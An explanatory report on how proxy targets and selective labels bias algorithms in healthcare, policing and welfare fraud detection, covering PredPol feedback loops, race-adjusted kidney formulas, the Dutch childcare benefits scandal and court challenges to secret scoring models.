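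Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Picking at random from groups of people with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because they kept the same features and training process, the reduction is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias. However, the figure comes from a first trial on company data and doesn't measure what happened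 to patients afterwards.

### Cost targets in 2025 and 2026

Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, typically offers care management to about 3–5% of members. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* that programmes still usually choose these members using scores that predict cost or hospital use.

Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, adjusts its payments to insurers using predicted spending. It predicts spending with a score based on age, sex and recorded diagnoses, and scores of this kind affect payments or quality ratings for at least 65 million Americans. *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score* (Parikh, Linn and colleagues, 2025) tested the score on 4.2 million people, using deaths as a measure of health that does not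 depend on how much care someone gets. Rural patients cost less than the score predicted, about a tenth less if they were also on Medicaid. Yet rural deaths were 17% higher than patients' age, sex and diagnoses would suggest, while urban deaths were 4% lower.

It is harder to say who loses money as a result. When a score overpredicts rural spending, insurers receive more than they currently spend on rural patients, though perhaps less than those patients' health would justify. The score may also miss some of their health risk, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

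A newer Medicare algorithm, Franklin, also predicts cost. In *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), including Parikh, trained it to predict one-year costs more accurately than the official score. Predicting cost makes sense when the purpose is to cover an insurer's bills, and greater accuracy then helps, but it does not make the prediction a better guide to who is ill.

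The pattern also appears in India. In *Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) used a survey of 55,698 people aged 45 and over. They trained one model on everyone and another only on people who reported no unmet need for care, and compared their predictions for the whole population. The first model predicted 137,488 outpatient visits, almost exactly the 137,301 that people had made. The second predicted about 9% more. For hospital admissions, the second model's predictions were 28% higher than the first's among poorer people, but only 1% higher among richer people.

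Those gaps are a rough guide to how much care people went without. Lee and colleagues point out that people who report no unmet need also differ from everyone else in other ways. The first model also had a feature for unmet need that the second could not use, and when the researchers removed it, the overall gaps fell to between 6% and 7%. Still, the first model's predictions are accurate for use of care but probably too low as estimates of need.

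### The difficulty of measuring need

Using cost as a target is defensible because nobody has a ready-made record of need. Insurers already hold detailed data on spending, while health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Cost was also the industry's usual measure. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

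Other measures of need also have faults. A count of chronic conditions misses undiagnosed illnesses and weights mild and severe conditions equally. Deaths are easy to count, but they are a poor measure of need for someone with crippling arthritis. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical models before hospitals use them, sets three conditions for a measure of need. The measure must not be calculated from the model's target or the data behind that target, it must come from outside the data that feed the model, and a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than use of care. By these standards, the blood tests in Obermeyer's study are stronger evidence than a tally of diagnoses from insurance claims. If a hospital has no measure that qualifies, *RISED* treats the fairness check as inconclusive and calls for the hospital to obtain one.

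Statistical tools can help people choose between imperfect targets. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, estimate how much data a model would need to learn the patterns in each group's records. If the estimates differ widely for people with the same label, the label may cover different kinds of patient in each group. Using only 1,024 patients, they found a clear difference between high-risk Black and white patients with cost targets, but no significant difference when the target was chronic conditions. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a test of whether a model predicts something it should not. Neither method can define need, so someone with medical knowledge still has to propose the candidate targets.

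Need may not be the right target either. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most from extra care, which isn't always true. A comatose patient on a ventilator has great needs, but a nurse who phones about appointments can do little for them. Someone who has just started insulin may cost less to treat and benefit far more from the nurse's calls.

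Sheth and colleagues ranked patients by predicted benefit, meaning how much the programme was likely to reduce their emergency visits and hospital stays. They compared two groups of clinics in Washington State, with 9,266 patients in total. Clinics that switched to the new ranking had 92 fewer such visits per 1,000 patient-months than clinics that kept ranking by risk. The staff making the calls did not know which ranking they had. But managers chose which clinics switched instead of assigning them at random, and several of the researchers work for the company that provides the care. The method also has part of the original problem. It considered only the 30% of patients with the highest predicted use of hospitals and counted benefit as a reduction in that use, so a patient who needs care but stays away from hospital would probably still rank low.

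### Race in kidney formulas

Some laboratory results in medicine are also stand-ins. Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring GFR directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. Muscular people tend to have more creatinine even if their kidneys are healthy, so the formula has to allow for muscle mass.

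The first widely used formula for estimating kidney function, from 1999, raised every Black patient's estimate by 21%, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. A later version raised it by 16%. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) describes this history. These formulas used a protected characteristic, race, directly as a proxy for muscle mass, whereas in Rotterdam language skill had stood in for migrant background.

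The adjustment mattered most near a threshold. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated GFR falls to 20. If the formula gave 18 before the adjustment, a white patient qualified, but a Black patient's result was multiplied by 1.21 to give 21.8, which was too high. The Black patient could not qualify on GFR until the unadjusted figure fell to 16.5. Patients could also qualify by starting dialysis, but by then their kidneys had largely failed.

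In 2021, a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended a formula without race, and the national transplant network made it compulsory in July 2022. The change did not help people already on the waiting list, so from January 2023 the network gave hospitals a year to find Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and backdate their waiting time.

Obayemi and colleagues followed this up at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. Of 274 Black patients the network had identified as possible candidates, 109 gained time. The gains ranged from one month to 21 years, with an average of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney. Another 104 gained nothing because the hospital could not find old test results showing that they would have qualified earlier. Many patients have their blood tested at emergency departments or independent laboratories,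 whose records a transplant centre may not see. Two other hospitals reported success rates of 26% and 54%.

These are large gains for the people concerned. Obayemi and colleagues say the changes undoubtedly saved lives, but that claim goes beyond their data. They had no comparison group, and moving one patient up the queue for scarce kidneys moves others down.

The old formulas may have been more accurate than they looked. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) say that the race adjustment made the estimates roughly accurate for both Black and non-Black patients, and that creatinine formulas without it typically make Black patients' kidneys look worse than they are. That could lead to mistaken diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. They argue that policymakers who want more Black patients to receive transplants should debate that goal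 openly rather than pursue it through a biased estimate of kidney function.

Obayemi and colleagues, by contrast, call the muscle explanation a misconception. Both sides may be partly right. A multiplier can give the correct average for a group even if the reasoning behind it is poor, and still be badly wrong for a slightly built Black patient or a muscular white one. "Black" is also a very broad category on which to base a biological adjustment. According to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*, the main American research group studied African Americans, while its European counterpart recruited Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo.

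A better solution is to measure something that makes adjusting for race unnecessary. Cystatin C, a protein in the blood, depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Coots and colleagues report that formulas using it are approximately accurate across groups without a race term. But the formula that the transplant network made mandatory uses creatinine.

### Oxygen readings on darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs some of the light, and the reading tends to be too high on darker skin. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes this as a systematic racial bias that passes into electronic health records, which developers then use to build AI models.

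Suppose two patients both have a true blood oxygen level of 88%. A pulse oximeter shows 88% for the one with lighter skin and 91% for the one with darker skin. A model that raises an alert below 90% will miss the second patient, even though it applies the same rule to everyone and has no information about race.

The error is even harder to find if the same device supplies the labels. If the model's target is a recorded reading below 90%, anyone who checks the model against the files will count the missing alert as correct, because the second patient's file contains no such reading. An arterial blood test would reveal the mistake, but hospitals do that test far less often because it is invasive. A model could learn to correct the readings if it had enough of those test results as labels and a measurement of skin tone as a feature. Without any information about skin tone, it would have much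 less evidence on which to base a correction.

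## When police records become training data

An offence enters police records only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it. Hospitals have a similar gap on a smaller scale when they skip the arterial blood test and so never find out that the oximeter was wrong. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that labels exist only for cases someone chose to examine. Rotterdam's model had this problem because the city trained it partly on people it had investigated after tips. Scores for reoffending, such as the American COMPAS, have it too, because nobody can observe what a prisoner would have done if released. CNAF avoided it by checking a random sample of households. A police force can't easily do the same, because there is no list of offences to sample from.

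### What an arrest measures

An arrest usually requires an offence, an officer who learns of it, and a decision to arrest someone instead of letting them go. A model trained to predict arrests as a proxy for crime therefore predicts police behaviour as well as offending, and for some offences police behaviour matters more. The Markup (2021), a newsroom that investigates technology, found that police in Homewood, Alabama, arrested Black people for cannabis offences at 50 times the rate of white people. National surveys show similar drug use across races. A model trained on Homewood's arrests could predict future arrests very well and still be a poor guide to who uses cannabis.

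Police databases also hold offences that led to no arrest. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) divides these records into reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, and discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. People often report a burglary of their home, but they do not report buying cannabis. Discovered incidents depend directly on where a force sends its officers.

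### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but past patrols concentrated on A, so the database holds 60 incidents from A and 40 from B. The force has ten officers, and each finds five offences a month wherever they patrol. The table shows how the records grow under two rules for using them.

| | Patrols divided in proportion to records | All patrols sent to the district with more records |
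|---|---|---|
| Start | A 60, B 40 (A has 60%) | A 60, B 40 (A has 60%) |
| After 1 month | A 90, B 60 (60%) | A 110, B 40 (73%) |
| After 2 months | A 120, B 80 (60%) | A 160, B 40 (80%) |
| After 12 months | A 420, B 280 (60%) | A 660, B 40 (94%) |

Under the first rule, six officers go to A and find 30 offences, and four go to B and find 20. The new records have the same 60:40 split as the old ones, so the original imbalance persists. A manager who checked the forecast would find it perfectly accurate, because A accounts for 60% of newly recorded incidents every month, as predicted.

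The imbalance grows under the second rule because B drops out of the data. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes such a loop in an immigrant neighbourhood with average crime, where extra police attention produces extra records, which are then used to justify more police. Software that selects only the highest-scoring places each day is closer to the second rule than the first.

### The Oakland simulation

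Measuring how far police records depart from real crime requires a count of crime that doesn't come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid covering Oakland, California. They did this by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents matching the city's make-up. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white and low-income areas, West Oakland and the streets around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

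Lum and Isaac then ran Oakland's drug-crime records through the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the most widely used American crime-prediction programs. It comes from a model of earthquake aftershocks and forecasts the crime rate in an area at time t as

μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's usual rate and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime there. Every recorded crime raises the forecast. θ is the expected number of further crimes that follow from it, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The algorithm uses no information about race, but for each day of 2011 it chose squares that were already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the groups.

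In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data used for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and untargeted squares widened over the year. The simulation shows how the algorithm would respond to the extra crimes, but it doesn't measure how many more crimes real patrols would find.

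PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods, conceding much of the argument about drug-crime data. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because an independent measure existed, and that the feedback result would hold even if their map of drug use was wrong. Some customers used the software to predict drug crime anyway. The Markup later counted nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey, and MacDonald answered that PredPol advised against this but left the choice to police agencies.

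### When the loop runs away

Ensign and colleagues modelled this mathematically as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the force draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

If the officer is equally likely to find crime in both districts, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on chance and the starting numbers. This value is a random draw from a beta distribution with the starting numbers as its parameters. An urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black balls will usually settle between 50% and 70% red, with no tendency to move towards the correct share of 50%.

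If the rates differ at all, the urn fills up with one colour. Suppose an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should get 11 ÷ 21, or 52.4%, of the patrols. If the urn starts evenly split, 52.4% of the new balls will be black. But once 52.4% of all the balls are black, B gets more visits as well as more crime per visit, so its share of new balls rises to 54.8% and keeps rising towards 100%.

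With a gap this small, though, an urn that started with 100 balls of each colour would need about 3.5 trillion balls before 90% of them were black. Larger gaps speed the process up. So does discarding old records, which real software does to respond to recent crime. Ensign and colleagues tested this with three Oakland districts where police had recorded 609, 379 and 7 drug incidents. Estimates of actual drug use were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. When each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, the simulations moved towards sending every patrol to the first district within 1,000 days. Its correct share of patrols was 56.7% when paired with the second district and 61.0% when paired with the third.

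Reports from residents restrain the loop because they arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Let d be the rate at which officers discover crime in a district and r the rate at which residents report it, with weights w_d and w_r that add up to 1. A's long-run share of the records, x, is then the solution between 0 and 1 of

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + w_r·r_A = 0

where Δ = w_d(d_B − d_A) and R = w_r(r_A + r_B). If the model ignores discoveries, Δ is zero and x equals A's share of reports. If it ignores reports, x goes to 0 or 1. With equal weights, the equation gives Oakland's first district 60% of patrols against the second and 66% against the third. That is a much smaller error than 100%, but it relies on residents reporting crime at the same rate everywhere.

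#### The proposed correction

The researchers propose discarding a larger share of the crimes that patrols discover in places police visit more often. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and 10 to B, and half of the patrols in each area find a crime. The force records 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. It then gives each record from A a 10% chance of being kept and each record from B a 90% chance, which leaves an average of 4.5 from each area. It keeps all crimes reported by residents.

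A police force could do this without changing the software, since the correction only filters the input data. In simulations with the PredPol algorithm, the corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if discoveries and reports don't track true crime rates. For example, if officers search people more aggressively in A, an hour of patrol there produces more records than an hour in B, and adjusting for patrol hours will not remove the difference.

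### The Los Angeles trial

The strongest evidence in PredPol's favour comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol in their spare time during shifts. Random assignment determined whether the algorithm or a police analyst chose that day's boxes, and the officers did not know which had chosen them. Brantingham and Mohler are among PredPol's founders, but the random assignment makes the trial a better test of what happened when officers used the software than a simulation would be.

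The racial mix of arrests across the divisions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. In the Southwest division, for example, police arrested 1,887 Black people on analyst days and 1,818 on algorithm days. The total number of arrests did not rise significantly either. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled:

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analysts | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm |
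|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes contained about twice as much reported crime. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest change in who was arrested there. In Southwest's boxes, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

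The trial compared software with human analysts, so it can't show that either was fair, as the researchers acknowledge. It also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Both kinds of map covered the same divisions, so the analysts also had access to any extra records from algorithm days. A feedback loop that took months to develop could therefore have affected both kinds of map.

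Patrols may also deter crime, which would weaken the feedback loop because the software would send police elsewhere as recorded crime fell. In Los Angeles, with an average amount of patrolling, reported crime fell by an estimated 7.4% on days when the algorithm chose where to patrol and by 3.5% on days when analysts did, although the difference was too uncertain to be conclusive. The loop is therefore most plausible for offences that officers mainly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and less plausible for burglary and car theft, which the Los Angeles model predicted.

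### Using victims' reports instead

Brantingham and colleagues argue that this is why the choice of data matters. They say most place-based systems rely on crimes that the public reports, so any feedback loop would lead police towards places where people are asking for help. This is a good argument with respect to crimes that police discover themselves. But even without the effect of patrols, the data still depend on who calls the police and whether the police record what they are told.

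*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) describes reporting and recording as two phases, but combines them into a single reporting rate because police forces almost never provide the data needed to separate them. It cites research in Kensington in which the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. If two districts each have 100 burglaries but the police record 60 in one and 30 in the other, a model will recommend twice as many patrols for the first, leaving the second with too little protection.

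The bias can also go the other way. According to 2019 federal figures, only 41% of victims of violent crime in the US told the police, and white victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims. Such reporting gaps would make crime in white areas look rarer than it is. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used crime records from Baltimore, applied one average reporting rate to every neighbourhood and did not model the effect of patrols on crime. The paper discusses these limits and suggests that the direction of the bias could reverse over longer periods. Bias in police data therefore does not necessarily always fall on the same group, and a correction for one city may not suit another.

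### What PredPol predicted

The Markup obtained PredPol's actual forecasts because the company had left them on an unprotected server. Its reporters excluded predictions from periods when a police force was not using the software, which left 5.9 million predictions for 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. In each jurisdiction, they compared the 5% of census areas that had the most predictions, and the 5% that had the fewest, to the jurisdiction as a whole.

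| Group | Jurisdictions where its share was higher than average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where its share was higher than average in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

Households earning under $45,000 were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. But in Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks in wealthier, whiter neighbourhoods. Across all census areas, the correlation between predictions and the share of Black residents was weak, with a median of 0.16.

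MacDonald called the data erroneous and incomplete, and said that areas received more predictions because their residents reported more crime. The Markup's figures cannot test that explanation because they show where the predictions fell, not how much crime there was. They do show who would have been subject to the extra patrols. An earlier study led by one of PredPol's founders had reached a similar conclusion about Indianapolis, estimating that Latino residents would have had two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. It proposed a modified algorithm that reduced the gap but was somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, saying it would give less protection to the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

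#### Accuracy in Plainfield

A feedback loop can develop only if officers follow the predictions, and in Plainfield, New Jersey, they almost never did. Patrols were in the predicted area at the predicted time for only 129 of 23,760 predictions, and officials described even those visits as coincidences. This made Plainfield a useful place to test the predictions' accuracy, because patrols could hardly have deterred the predicted crimes.

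The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examined the 23,631 predictions made between February and December 2018 for locations that police did not patrol. Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 matched a reported crime of that type, or 0.6%. For burglary the rate was 0.1%. The Markup judged this slightly better than picking locations at random.

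Those percentages make the software look worse than it was, because it issued far more predictions than there were crimes. Plainfield recorded 139 robberies and aggravated assaults, so even if each had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been only about 2.4%. A fairer measure is the share of reported crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. That is still low for 80 predictions a day. Plainfield's crime reports did not record whether an officer or a member of the public had noticed the offence, which a force would need to know to apply Ensign's correction.

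### Scoring people

Some police forces have scored individuals as well as places. In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit further crimes. Lum and Isaac recount that he was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list", which drew on arrest data and location. The system, which became known as the Strategic Subject List, scored people's risk of involvement in gun violence, either as perpetrators or victims. A high score could therefore mean that someone needed protection, but the visit treated McDaniel as a suspect.

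In 2017 the *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained the database and reported that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some with no violent record. This figure doesn't show how many scores were wrong, because the risk of being shot may be very unequal. The 2016 evaluation of the pilot by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood is more direct evidence of a problem. They found no significant effect on crime but a higher arrest rate among people on the list. When a score uses arrests as a feature and also leads to more arrests, it creates a feedback loop for individual people instead of neighbourhoods.

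The *Tampa Bay Times* found that deputies from the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had made more than 12,500 checks on people its system predicted would offend. At least one in ten of the people listed were minors, and many of these minors had only one or two previous arrests.

### Who still uses these tools

Many American police forces have stopped using PredPol, mostly because they did not find it useful. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup in 2021, 11 had stopped. The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they didn't need to pay for information they already had. Only officials in Elgin, Illinois, raised concerns about the racial and income disparities. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar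 product, but said it had not bought the prediction code.

According to a 404 Media investigation relayed by Techdirt in September 2026, US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. They pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. If the results of searching these drivers become labels for later predictions, they will be as selective as arrest records, because there will be no results for drivers whom police leave alone.

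Amnesty International UK's 2025 report *Automated Racism* found that at least 33 UK police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used tools to predict crime or profile people. Prolific North reported that 32 of them had used tools based on geography. Amnesty International named the Metropolitan Police, West Midlands, Essex, and Avon and Somerset among the 33. It also criticised Greater Manchester Police for gang profiling that could be done without evidence of offending, and called for a ban. The count includes past use, so fewer forces may have a working system in 2026.

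The government wants police to adopt new technology faster, and its Police Reform White Paper proposes that a new National Police Service buy it centrally for forces across the country. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes plans for much more data sharing between forces, along with AI tools under development with the American company Palantir to analyse sensitive data and the contents of mobile phones. Pooling data would give a model more records, but it would still leave out unrecorded crimes, and a force that stops people more often would contribute more of the data.

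Liberty, a civil-rights group, is calling for limits before that happens: compulsory independent testing, a ban on systems found to discriminate, and a regulator to enforce the rules. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November 2026. UK Parliament's *New inquiry* (2026) lists facial recognition, call handling and transcription among current uses but does not mention crime prediction. The committee is taking written evidence until 3 February on how forces use AI and what safeguards they need.

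## Scores that people cannot see or challenge

A mistake in a score does less damage when somebody can notice it. Suppose a benefits agency's model adds points for shared addresses, and the agency still lists a claimant at her old address, where another family now claims benefits. She could correct the record in five minutes, but she doesn't know she has a score. The official who gets her file sees a high score but not the reasons for it, so he goes through the whole claim and finds a missing signature. If she appeals, the hearing will be about the signature. The wrong address stays in the database and raises her score again the next year.

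In *Code and Consequences*, a study of fraud detection in welfare, Gilman (2026) calls hearings "essentially useless when the black box remains closed". This is true when people dispute why an agency picked them, but less so when they can prove their case in another way, as a patient can with a doctor's report.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. The state covers between a third and 96% of parents' costs, depending on their income. It pays in advance and corrects the amount later, so an error can leave a family with a large debt. From 2013 the tax authority, which ran the scheme, used a "risk classification model" to score applications and renewals. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, mainly from government documents and an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

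The tax authority developed the model by comparing past applications it considered correct with ones it considered incorrect. The model had several dozen features, and an application earned one or more points for each that applied. The model was partly self-learning, meaning it could change how it scored people without a programmer making the change. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official.

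One of the features was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept. In an invented example, a low income adds four points, long childcare hours add three and not being Dutch adds two, and officials only have time to check applications with eight points or more. They will check a foreign parent with a low income and long hours, who has nine points, but not a Dutch parent in the same position, who has seven. The tax authority had a reason to check whether foreign parents lived in the country legally, since the benefit depended on it. But it could have checked that directly, without treating every foreign parent as a higher risk.

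#### What happened after a high score

When the model selected an application, the family's payments were suspended immediately. The official who reviewed the application was not told why its score was high. Officials then requested more evidence, and parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer.

The tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, if a childcare contract was missing a signature or the parents were late paying their own share of the costs. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, the tax authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt, and some couples divorced. The tax authority had a reason to be severe, because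 it had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

For two decades the tax authority also kept secret blacklists of possible fraudsters, which included unsubstantiated tips. According to a news article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, people could not find out why they were on a list, and being on one raised their score in the childcare system. An unfounded accusation could therefore lead to an investigation years later, and neither the parent nor the official would have known what had prompted it.

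After a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, the government resigned in January 2021. By June, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. In December, the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for discriminatory use of data on applicants' dual nationality.

#### How much the model contributed

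Amnesty International calls the model a small, though important, part of the scandal, which people often describe as the work of an algorithm. The harsh recovery rules did not come from the model, and they would also have ruined families that officials noticed in other ways. Officials also selected people by nationality themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

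The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed every application from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be selected for checks (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). This is good evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't show how many points, or how many investigations, came from the citizenship feature, because it covers several ways of selecting people and "foreign descent" includes many Dutch citizens. Deleting that feature might have helped less than hoped, because other features could have acted as proxies for it. Estimating how many families would have avoided checks without the model would require its weights and the old scores.

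### Two courts, two secret models

The Dutch government devised another fraud-detection system, SyRI, in 2014. SyRI applied risk models to data from many public databases and produced "risk alerts" about individuals (Asser Institute, 2020). Four local authorities used it to list people suspected of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

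In February 2020 the Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI. Its *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) found a violation of Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life. The government had withheld the risk model and its indicators even from the judges, arguing that people might adjust their behaviour if they knew them. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they could not check whether the system was biased against the poor and immigrant neighbourhoods where authorities had used it, and they counted this against the government. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* reports that the court ordered the government to stop using SyRI.

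The wider argument about profiling in the Netherlands continued after the ruling. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

An American court faced a similar problem in 2016 and reached nearly the opposite result. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending. The company that made COMPAS treated its weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy without knowing how the company had calculated them.

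In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information used for the score, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the court barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every report containing a score to carry warnings, including that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about the treatment of minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

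Being able to check the inputs helps, but a New York case shows why it may not be enough. The state's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in 2016 after he received a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler recounted that he found a wrong answer in his assessment but could not show how much it had raised the score, because he did not know the weights. The Wisconsin warnings have the same weakness, since a judge who reads that a tool may overrate some groups still cannot tell whether a particular score is too high, or by how much.

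### Home care cut by formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme also used a secret formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When it cut many of those budgets in the early 2010s, families asked why, and the state replied that the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued, and the court made the state disclose the formula.

Experts then found basic statistical faults. The state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it collected to build the formula because they were incomplete or contained errors. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and that using it violated the constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to fix it, and a later settlement required the state to replace it. The trade-secret claim had delayed the discovery of faults that a competent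 statistician could find fairly quickly.

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a Medicaid patient needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not say why. The state defended the change as more objective than leaving the decision to individual nurses, which was a reasonable aim. But lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas examined the algorithm and found that the software did not handle cerebral palsy correctly.

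In 2018 a state judge blocked the Arkansas algorithm because officials had adopted it without properly notifying the public and inviting comments. The ruling was narrower than the one in Idaho and left the state free to adopt another formula, which it did the following year.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. UnitedHealth, the largest seller, uses its subsidiary naviHealth to manage members' stays in nursing facilities after hospital treatment. According to Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, one of naviHealth's tools, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of care they will need. Potter describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's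 Where It Actually Stands* (2026). UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

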